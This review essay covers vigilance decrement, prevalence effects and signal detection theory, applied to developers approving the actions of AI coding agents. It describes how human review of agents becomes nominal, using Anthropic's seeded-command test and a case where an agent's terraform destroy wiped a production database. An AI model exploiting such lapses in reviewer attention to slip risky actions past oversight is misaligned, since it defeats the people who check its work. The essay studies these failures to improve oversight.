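# Vigilance decrement and approval fatigue in the human review of reliable automated systems

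## What a human reviewer of an automated system has to do

A human reviewer of an automated system has to catch its errors by monitoring the system, checking its output or deciding whether to approve its actions. Process plants and airlines have relied on such reviewers for decades. Software developers now review the work of AI coding agents, which are programs that use language models to write code, run commands and change files.

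Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a typical case. In manual mode, it stops and prompts the developer before any action that needs permission. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command and the question "Do you want to proceed?". The developer can approve the command, approve it and stop further prompts for that kind of command, or refuse. The right answer is nearly always yes, so the developer presses a key, the command runs, and another prompt appears a few seconds later.

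That series may include a command that the developer should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt per session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The figures are Anthropic's own, from a post that promotes its alternative to manual prompts. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so developers on their own machines may do better. Still, most testers approved the dangerous command, which suggests that human review may lose its effect even while it remains formally in place.

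### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic paper on this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is some forty years older than AI agents. It is about industrial process control, with examples from the flight deck, where automatic controls had taken over normal running and a human operator stayed on to watch and step in. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, based her five-page argument on other people's studies and ran no experiment for it. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect.

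Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes two problems with designers trying to remove operators from a system because they think operators are unreliable. Designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating trouble. And the operator still has to do whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about how to support.

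One of these leftover tasks is taking over when the automation fails. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may perform like an inexperienced one and set the process oscillating when they take control. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than average. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which an operator who has to take over suddenly cannot do.

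The other task is monitoring, and Bainbridge made two arguments about it. The first is about attention. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, so an automatic alarm must monitor it instead. But she thought the operator would not notice if the alarm itself stopped working after the automatic systems had run acceptably for a long time. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

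Her second argument, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", would hold even for a person whose attention never flagged. The plant has an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, taking in more variables and working faster. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the controller is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should settle which decisions to accept.

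The second argument needs some adjustment for AI agents. Unlike a chemical process, a coding agent that has stopped for permission waits for an answer, so the developer can open the script and read it first. The main obstacle is that each minute of reading uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Bainbridge also described monitoring as very boring but very responsible work that gives operators no opportunity to acquire or keep the qualities the responsibility requires. Workers whose skilled job has been reduced to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last sign of their old status. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Her last irony, and the most important for reliable systems, is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment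 in operator training.

She proposed giving operators alarms for improbable events, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary, though she warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them. Displays could show target values next to actual ones, but she conceded that nobody will watch a screen for a failure that almost never happens. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it can no longer be controlled. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace that the person can follow, even if that is somewhat less efficient. To maintain operators' skills, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators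 alert, since they would stop trusting it.

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three domains to look for ironies from her list that persisted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents and claim that long use of such systems wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents in particular as still emerging.

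### Watching, checking and approving

Like Bainbridge's operator, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was watching for a rare failure one night in February 2026. He had set Claude Code to skip permission prompts, as he explained in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and was following its output while it deleted some duplicate cloud resources. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, a command that removes everything listed in the current state file of Terraform, a tool for managing infrastructure. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that this "looked logical", so he did not stop it. He had missed that the agent had already unpacked an archive containing the state file for his live systems. The command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the automated backups. Amazon's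 support staff found a surviving copy and restored it a day later. Inattention only partly explains the mistake, because Grigorev saw the command but misjudged it after overlooking the more routine step of unpacking the archive.

When the job is instead to check each output, the reviewer receives a finished piece of work, such as a code change, and accepts it or sends it back. The reviewer sets the pace and has all the material, but the job is still not easy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which about half said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

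Another task is answering requests for approval, as in the Claude Code example. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey that followed the interviews, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Approving an agent's commands is a different task from checking its code, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code that the developer later reviews. Care in checking code also doesn't seem to carry over to approving commands. Among the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the remaining developers. The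 difference was not statistically significant. Both measures are self-reports from volunteers, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than the percentages themselves.

Watchers have too few events to respond to, while approvers have too many. The system carries on when a watcher stops paying attention, but it waits when an approver does, which gives the approver a reason to press yes. But watchers, checkers and approvers all face long runs of cases with the same right answer, and after enough of them they have the answer ready before they look at the case. Reviewers can also switch tasks. For example, a developer who chooses "don't ask again" on a prompt stops approving that kind of command and is, at best, watching for it from then on.

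### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions made on uncertain evidence, offers a way to score a reviewer at any of these tasks. In a made-up example, a reviewer checks 1,000 items, 20 of which are wrong.

| | 20 wrong items | 980 correct items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports an error | 12 hits | 49 false alarms | 61 |
| Reviewer accepts the item | 8 misses | 931 correct acceptances | 939 |

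The error rate, *p*, is the share of the system's outputs or actions that are wrong, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate, *h*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, here 12 in 20, or 60%. Missed errors make up *p*(1 − *h*) of all items, or 0.8%, which corresponds to the 8 misses in the table.

This reviewer made the right decision on 943 items, while someone who accepted everything without looking would have been right on 980. The share of right decisions is therefore a very poor measure of review when errors are rare, because someone who doesn't review at all can score higher than someone who makes an honest effort.

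The detection rate has a weakness of its own, which is that it cannot explain why a reviewer misses things. For that, the theory separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is how well a person can tell an error from a correct output, whatever their readiness to report one. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting. Both come from *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*, which is 49 in 980 or 5% here. In the standard version of the model,

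d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*)  and  c = −½ [z(*h*) + z(*f*)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the reviewer in the table, d′ is about 1.9 and the criterion c about 0.7. A positive c means a leaning towards acceptance.

If the detection rate falls from 60% to 30%, the reviewer catches only 6 of the 20 errors. If the cause is a stricter criterion and sensitivity is unchanged, false alarms also fall, from 49 to about 8. The reviewer can still tell errors from correct items as well as before but wants more evidence before flagging an item, which may be reasonable when errors are rare and each false alarm wastes time. If false alarms stay at 49 instead, sensitivity has dropped to about 1.1 and the reviewer has become worse at telling errors from correct items.

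Reviewers can have low sensitivity because the prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, and the prompt does not show that code. Even a fully alert reviewer who sees only the prompt has almost no basis for judging whether the command is safe.

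### Nominal and effective review

As a system improves, misses fall in proportion to errors if the reviewer's detection rate *h* stays fixed. If *h* falls too, some of that gain is lost. Suppose the error rate *p* drops from 2% to 0.5% while *h* drops from 60% to 20%. Misses per 1,000 items then fall from 8 to 4, but they would have fallen to 2 if *h* had stayed at 60%. The system as a whole is still safer than it was, but the reviewer contributes less to that safety, and anyone who relies on the reviewer to catch a rare disaster has lost most of that protection.

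Nominal review exists in the procedure and the records, regardless of how many errors it catches. Effective review catches a useful share of errors, and how large that share must be depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Mitchell and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that the presence of an overseer "does not entail reliable oversight". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites warnings from the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic that users who get used to confirmation prompts begin to approve them without scrutiny, so the prompts no longer work as a check.

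Approval rates alone don't show how carefully someone is reviewing. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but if 2% of an agent's requests deserved refusal, a faultless reviewer would still approve 98%. Finding *h* requires knowing which items were wrong. One way to know is to place known errors, called seeded errors, among real cases, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

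### Different causes of missed errors

Several processes could lead people to stop paying close attention to what they are approving, though popular accounts tend to attribute all of this to fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, for example, calls this inattention approval fatigue.

Vigilance decrement is a decline in detection, or a slowing of responses, the longer someone performs a monitoring task, and it can affect people who started well rested. Automation complacency is checking a system less than the task requires because it has seemed reliable. Automation bias is accepting an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, which can happen on the first case. Alert fatigue is responding less to warnings after many that were false, irrelevant or repeated. Habituation is responding less to a stimulus simply because it is repeated, even if every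 earlier warning was justified. Ordinary tiredness comes from long hours or lost sleep and impairs most other work too.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test would fit at least four of these causes: vigilance decrement, complacency, habituation and tiredness. They need different remedies. A break might restore a tired tester, and a redesigned prompt might reduce habituation, but neither seems likely to change the behavior of someone who has seen fifty harmless commands and concluded that the agent can be trusted.

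## How attention declines during a long watch

Research on vigilance decrement began with radar observers in the Second World War. On long British air patrols over the Bay of Biscay, observers watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, despite extensive training and strong reasons to concentrate. Radar operators at the time worked eight-hour shifts, according to Noyes's history of the subject. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, whose experiments Bainbridge later cited, to study the problem.

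### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer moving around a dial. According to Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), the pointer moved 0.3 inches once a second along the edge of the dial, which had no scale or reference points. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inches instead. This double jump was the signal, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw it. The session lasted two hours.

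Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half hour. The pointer moved 1,800 times in that period, so roughly one movement in 150 was a double jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 in 20 minutes, which would be 1% of movements.

Detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session, according to the National Academies. The double jumps were no harder to see in the second hour than in the first, so the decline came from a change in the people watching.

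Shalev also describes several variations that Mackworth tried. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched, which made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the only call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth told a third group to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a danger zone, but this had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) class the telephone call as an interruption and note that simply urging people to be especially attentive did not help.

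Later experiments found the same decline with many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15, so someone on a two-hour watch spends most of it at the lower level. The size of the decline varies. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

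### What makes the decline steeper

Researchers distinguish between events, which are everything the observer has to inspect, and signals, which are the events to report. On Mackworth's clock, every movement was an event and every double jump was a signal. Detection improves when signals are more frequent but worsens when events are, and a fast event rate usually makes the decline over time steeper. This could be partly because adding events without adding signals makes each event less likely to be a signal. But the National Academies cite experiments that kept the proportion of signals constant and still found that observers did worse when events came faster.

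Uncertainty about when or where signals will appear also affects detection, although the evidence is mostly about the overall level of detection, not how fast it falls. People are quicker and more accurate when signals come at regular intervals. When signals can appear in several places, people detect fewer of them and concentrate on the most likely places. Performance dropped when Scerbo and colleagues made the timing of the events themselves irregular, so that observers could no longer rest between them.

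Studies conflict on how task complexity affects the decline. Jerison had people monitor three displays at once and found that detection declined from the first signal onward. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though their observers missed many signals throughout.

Memory load is easier to define. In a successive task, the observer has to compare each event with a remembered standard. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the comparison is present at once. Parasuraman compared the two in 1979 using sounds. His simultaneous task was to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, and his successive task was to notice when a repeated tone was slightly louder than usual. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, and participants rated their confidence after each one, which let him estimate sensitivity separately from the criterion.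 Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the faster rate. The criterion became stricter in all four conditions.

The main meta-analysis of lost sensitivity, by See and colleagues in 1995, suggests that the loss is more widespread than that. They combined 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Most conditions showed some loss, and the average effect size across all of them was 0.73, with a median of 0.55. See and colleagues calculated effect sizes by dividing the drop in sensitivity by the error term for changes over time. That term leaves out stable differences between people, so the figures are usually larger than ordinary standardized differences.

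The effect of event rate depended on the task. For successive judgments of physical features, such as brightness, the predicted loss rose from an effect size near zero at the slowest rate to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous judgments of symbols, such as digits, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, faster events slightly reduced the predicted loss. A reviewer of text or code judges symbols, so results from tasks with lights and tones may not apply.

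Teichner's (1972) synthesis of 37 studies found that detection during a watch depended mainly on how well people detected signals at the start. Shorter sessions will therefore not fix a reviewer's low initial detection rate.

### The dispute over lost sensitivity

Psychologists began to separate sensitivity from the criterion in 1963 and immediately disagreed about which of them changes during a watch. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that briefly paused, found that sensitivity itself fell. Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and mostly agreed with Broadbent and Gregory. He found that the criterion almost always became stricter and that sensitivity often did not change. When the change in sensitivity was statistically significant, it was a drop of about 20%.

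The 1995 meta-analysis shifted opinion towards the view that sensitivity really does decline. Thomson, Besner and Smilek then argued in 2016 that much of this decline was an artifact of measurement. Many modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that people make almost no false alarms. If people then adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, hits fall but false alarms, already near zero, barely can. The standard formula then gives a lower value for sensitivity even if sensitivity has not changed.

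Suppose, for example, that an observer's true d′ stays at 4 while the criterion *c* rises from 1 in the first half of a session to 1.5 in the second. The hit rate falls from 84% to 69%. The true false-alarm rate also falls, from about 0.13% to 0.02%, but with only 200 non-signals in each half, the observer will probably make no false alarms at all. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a rate of zero, the experimenter substitutes a small value, say 0.25%, in both halves. The calculated d′ then drops from 3.8 to 3.3, even though the observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

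Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words all named everyday objects. For the other group, some named creatures without four legs, which made false alarms more likely. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every word. When they counted only the four-legged animals and the creatures without four legs, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity did not fall.

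Critics replied that one experiment could not overturn decades of research. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to the theory and the methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. A later attempt to repeat the experiment online, *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), succeeded with corrected measures of signal detection but failed with traditional ones. These mixed results make the finding of Thomson and colleagues less secure but support their complaint that the choice of measure can determine the conclusion.

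Some of the measured decline in sensitivity may be an artifact of low false-alarm rates. In a large study by Luna and colleagues (2021), sensitivity appeared to decline only among participants who made almost no false alarms at the start. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) likewise argues that the usual tasks produce too few false alarms to measure sensitivity reliably. But the artifact cannot explain all of the decline, because Jane Mackworth and Taylor also found one with forced choice, where observers must pick one of the options and their reluctance to report a signal does not matter.

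### Lapses of attention

Forced choice does not settle the question, however, because an observer who has stopped looking will also choose wrongly. In 1963, Jerison and Pickett suggested studying whether observers were attending to the display at all. Someone who looks away or daydreams for part of a watch makes fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the usual calculations from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

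McCarley and Yamani (2021) found a way to separate them by varying how strong the signal was. The tasks in this line of research show two small marks whose separation changes from trial to trial, and the observer judges whether the separation counts as a signal. Plotting the share of "signal" responses against the separation *x* gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. A general form is

P("signal") = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + e^(−(*x* − μ)/σ)).

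The midpoint μ moves to the right when the observer wants more evidence. The spread σ grows, flattening the curve, when the observer is less able to tell separations apart. The lapse rate λ lowers the top of the curve, because an inattentive observer misses even the most obvious signals. The guess rate γ raises the bottom, because some responses don't depend on what was shown.

| Change during the watch | Effect on the curve | Errors a reviewer would miss |
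|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | Moves towards stronger signals | Mostly borderline ones |
| Lower sensitivity | Becomes flatter | Mostly those that closely resemble correct output |
| More lapses | Has a lower top | Obvious and subtle ones alike |

McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last parts of a watch in 99 young adults and found more lapses, a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. Later studies mostly confirmed the first two changes. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, an online replication by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), reported "decisive" evidence for more lapses and "strong" evidence for a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence for lower sensitivity. These are conventional Bayesian labels, and "anecdotal" means that the data barely favored a change. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as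 General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people by Román-Caballero and colleagues, also found changes in the criterion and lapses. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, a preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), attributed most of the decrement to the same two changes. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reported a change in guessing as well, and again no drop in sensitivity.

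*Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) also found a change in criterion but no loss of sensitivity, in a different kind of task. Klein and Feltmate conclude that it would be wrong to reject sensitivity loss in every task, and they want researchers to redo the older classification of tasks with methods that avoid the artifact. Current evidence is stronger for a stricter criterion and more lapses than for a loss of sensitivity.

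For anyone relying on a reviewer to stop a disaster, lapses are more worrying than a stricter criterion, because an inattentive reviewer can miss a blatantly dangerous command as easily as a subtle bug. A reviewer who has only adopted a stricter criterion should still catch the dangerous command.

### Why attention declines

One long-standing explanation is that watching uses up mental resources faster than they can recover. Fast event rates harm performance, which fits this explanation because more events mean more work. An experiment by Fisk and Schneider also fits. They trained people for several hundred trials until detection became automatic and took little effort. Performance then held steady, while it declined in tasks that still needed deliberate attention. The effect of brief interruptions is harder to explain this way. Jenkins found in 1958 that a 30-second interruption every five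 minutes greatly reduced the decline, and it is unclear what depleted resource could recover that quickly.

Underload theories attribute the decline to a task too dull to keep the mind engaged. Reports of mind-wandering rise during a session as accuracy falls, and Adams's complex displays, which gave people more to do, produced little decline. But if boredom were the whole explanation, a faster stream of events should generally improve performance, and it generally makes it worse. Warm, Dember and Hancock, quoted by Gawron (2019) in *The Watching*, called underload "a myth" because people find vigilance tasks mentally demanding and frustrating. This doesn't rule out underload, since forcing oneself to attend to something dull can be hard work.

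The opportunity-cost account holds that attention declines because, after a long stretch with few signals, other uses of it become more attractive, not because a resource runs out. If so, raising the stakes should improve performance immediately, without rest. Consistent with this, people detect more signals under threat of electric shock, and people who are more motivated and interested show less decline. But the shock result also fits a rival theory, that the decline comes from falling physiological arousal, and Gawron lists it as evidence for that theory. Other results count against the opportunity-cost account. Mackworth's danger-zone warnings had no effect, and the radar observers over the Bay of Biscay kept missing submarines even though the stakes were very high.

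Changing expectations may explain the stricter criterion without any loss of attention. Observers who begin by expecting too many signals respond too readily, then adjust as they learn how few there are. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. Training can create the false expectation because trainees usually see many signals in a short time. Gawron reports that training with fewer signals reduced the later decline. But changing expectations cannot explain why people miss obvious signals. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will cover all the findings, and there is good reason to agree, since the stricter criterion and lapses of attention are separate effects.

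### From the laboratory to paid work

Mackworth's participants saw a signal every two or three minutes, while the sentries See describes stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant. Paid observers also have more at stake than volunteers, more experience, and often other duties to break up the watch. Longer and emptier watches should make the decline worse, but the other differences may reduce it, so laboratory figures are a poor guide to the exact size of the decline in a particular job.

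Jerison worried that researchers were widening the gap. The psychologist Don Norman suggested changing vigilance tasks to produce more false alarms, so that signal detection theory would work better. Jerison objected that the near-absence of false alarms might be part of what defines a watch. Klein and Feltmate see the same tension throughout the field's history.

Direct measurements from workplaces are much scarcer than laboratory results. The wartime radar reports came from real patrols, but not from controlled tests. About half of the 30 or so studies from the 1970s that Swets reviewed were industrial, and his finding of a stricter criterion applies to them too. Researchers for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ran a test with a more realistic display than a blank clock. In it, 52 people watched simulated air traffic for two hours, with 16 targets always on the screen and 10 signals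 every half hour. The participants took longer to respond as the session went on.

The findings apply most directly to people who watch a system that keeps running. Checkers and approvers may still have lapses, but they do not face events at a fixed pace. In Anthropic's test, the fall in refusals after fifty or more prompts looks like a vigilance decrement, but refusals of dangerous commands alone cannot show whether testers had stopped reading or had become less willing to refuse. Counting refusals of harmless commands would help distinguish these explanations, and varying how obvious the danger was would help more.

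Vigilance decrement develops over minutes and hours, and a break can reverse it. A participant at a 1961 symposium on vigilance reported that practice from one day to the next can improve detection while reducing false alarms. Vigilance decrement therefore doesn't explain why a rested reviewer starting a new session checks less carefully than six months earlier. The explanation most likely involves the trust built up over those months.

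## Why rare errors are missed more often

Even rested people with unlimited time to look miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It differs from the problem Mackworth studied, in which observers had to catch a brief signal before it disappeared. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and airport screeners examine images that stay in view until they choose to move on.

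Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this effect in an artificial version of baggage screening. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background. When half of the displays contained a tool, participants missed 7% of the tools. The miss rate rose to 16% when one display in ten contained a tool and to 30% when one in a hundred did, according to Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*. False alarms were negligible.

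Many laboratories have since repeated the finding. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and one near 50%. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%, and few studies tested prevalences below 1%, where a reviewer of a very reliable system would work.

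### Radiologists and baggage screeners

Professionals miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancers at about 1% of what the radiologists read. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, so half of the cases they read showed cancer.

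The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false positive rate was somewhat lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. But the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, which may have made them more careful there. This weakness is almost impossible to avoid, because radiologists would notice at once if cancers became common in their daily work. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence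 did not affect how well radiologists could separate diseased from healthy cases overall, but their later analysis of the same data found a change in confidence ratings consistent with a shift in criterion.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested security officers on five sets of bags. Banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth, and the officers detected them better in that set, as Hopkin recounts in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The improvement carried over to the last set, so some of it may have come from practice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% among baggage screeners, but without a comparable rate at high prevalence, it is unclear how much rarity contributed. In a grant summary on Grantome,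 Wolfe reports that people who read cervical smears also miss more targets when targets are rare.

The largest differences come from a mobile game in which players search X-rayed bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these kinds each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) report in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players had more practice with the common items, which probably explains part of the gap.

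These results suggest that the rate of each kind of error matters, as well as the overall rate. A developer who finds ordinary bugs in an agent's work every day may still be poorly prepared for a command that deletes a database, because that kind of error almost never appears.

### Stricter judgments and shorter searches

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets are rare, people adopt a stricter criterion, so they need more evidence before they call something a target. They also proposed that people have a lower quitting threshold, so they stop looking and answer "absent" sooner.

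The evidence for a stricter criterion is that false alarms usually fall as misses rise. Wolfe and Van Wert also tested the reverse case by putting a target in 98% of simulated bags (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2010, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*). False alarms went up because participants had become more willing to report a target, as the theory predicts.

Eye-tracking provides some of the best evidence for shorter searches. A review of security-screening studies, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, reports that people look directly at fewer objects as targets become rarer. Wolfe and colleagues had inferred something similar from response times in 2005. Repeated correct "no" answers seemed to make participants faster, until they gave up in less time than they needed, on average, to find a target.

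How quickly people find targets also affects how soon they stop searching. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters secretly inserted targets into displays at chosen moments. When targets appeared after two seconds, participants came to answer "absent" about 25% faster than a control group, and they inspected fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds. If this holds for other kinds of checking, reviewers who mostly find easy errors will learn to stop before they reach the hard ones.

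Ending a search early reduces both hits and false alarms, as a lapse of attention does, so it can look like a strict criterion in the calculations. But a reviewer with a strict criterion sees the suspicious line of code and lets it pass, while one who has stopped early never reads it. Wolfe states in a grant summary that the change in criterion cannot explain the whole prevalence effect.

### Hasty answers

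Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people often notice the rare target, but only after pressing the "absent" key out of habit.

To test this, they had 20 young adults search for tools among 3 to 18 separate objects. Half of the participants could reverse an answer by pressing another key during the next trial.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, after corrections |
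|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the first. Of the corrections, 94.4% turned a miss into a hit, so people were catching real mistakes rather than just changing their minds. After corrections, the remaining differences between prevalence levels were not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

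Wolfe and colleagues already had evidence that haste was not the only cause of the misses. When they penalized participants for answering too fast, miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that participants might have avoided the penalty by waiting before they started to search, which would slow the answer without improving it. Haste does not easily explain the experiment with targets in 98% of bags. Participants made more false alarms without answering "present" any faster, so something other than speed had shifted their judgments. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people kept missing some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

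Madhavan and colleagues used a task in which participants did not have to press a key to answer "absent". They clicked on a dangerous object if they saw one in a bag, and otherwise waited for the four-second display to end. During training, participants caught 75% of the objects if half of their bags contained one, and 57% if a fifth did. The second group had seen fewer examples to learn from, and it reached 72% in a later block at the same prevalence, so inexperience probably explains much of the difference.

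Haste seems to be an important cause of misses in quick, repetitive searches and a minor one in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff thought it unlikely to affect radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Permission prompts are much closer to their experiment, except that if a developer notices the danger a second after pressing "yes", the command may already have run.

### The best criterion when errors are rare

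A reviewer who misses more errors as they become rarer may be making the best possible decisions. Suppose that what the reviewer sees in an item is *L* times as likely if the item is wrong as if it is correct. This number is called the likelihood ratio. The odds that the item is wrong were *p*/(1 − *p*) before the reviewer looked, and they are now *L* times that. Reporting an error is worthwhile if these odds, multiplied by what the reviewer gains by reporting a wrong item, exceed what the reviewer loses by reporting a correct one. The reviewer should therefore report an error whenever *L* is greater than

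β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss).

This is a standard result in signal detection theory. In the model used earlier for d′ and *c*, the best criterion is *c* = ln(β)/d′. The detection rate is *h* = Φ(d′/2 − *c*) and the false-alarm rate is *f* = Φ(−d′/2 − *c*), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion.

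For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and equal payoffs (the two sums in brackets are the same), an error rate of 1% gives a β of 99. The natural logarithm of β is about 4.6, so the best criterion is about 2.3. The reviewer then detects Φ(1 − 2.3), or about 10%, of the errors. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and for one case with unequal payoffs.

| Error rate *p* | Payoffs | Best β | Best detection rate | False-alarm rate |
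|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | Equal | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Equal | 999 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 1% | A miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer has the same ability and makes the same effort in every row. The detection rate falls from 84% to 0.7% only because a suspicious-looking item is increasingly likely to be harmless. At an error rate of 0.1%, the best policy with equal payoffs is almost the same as accepting everything.

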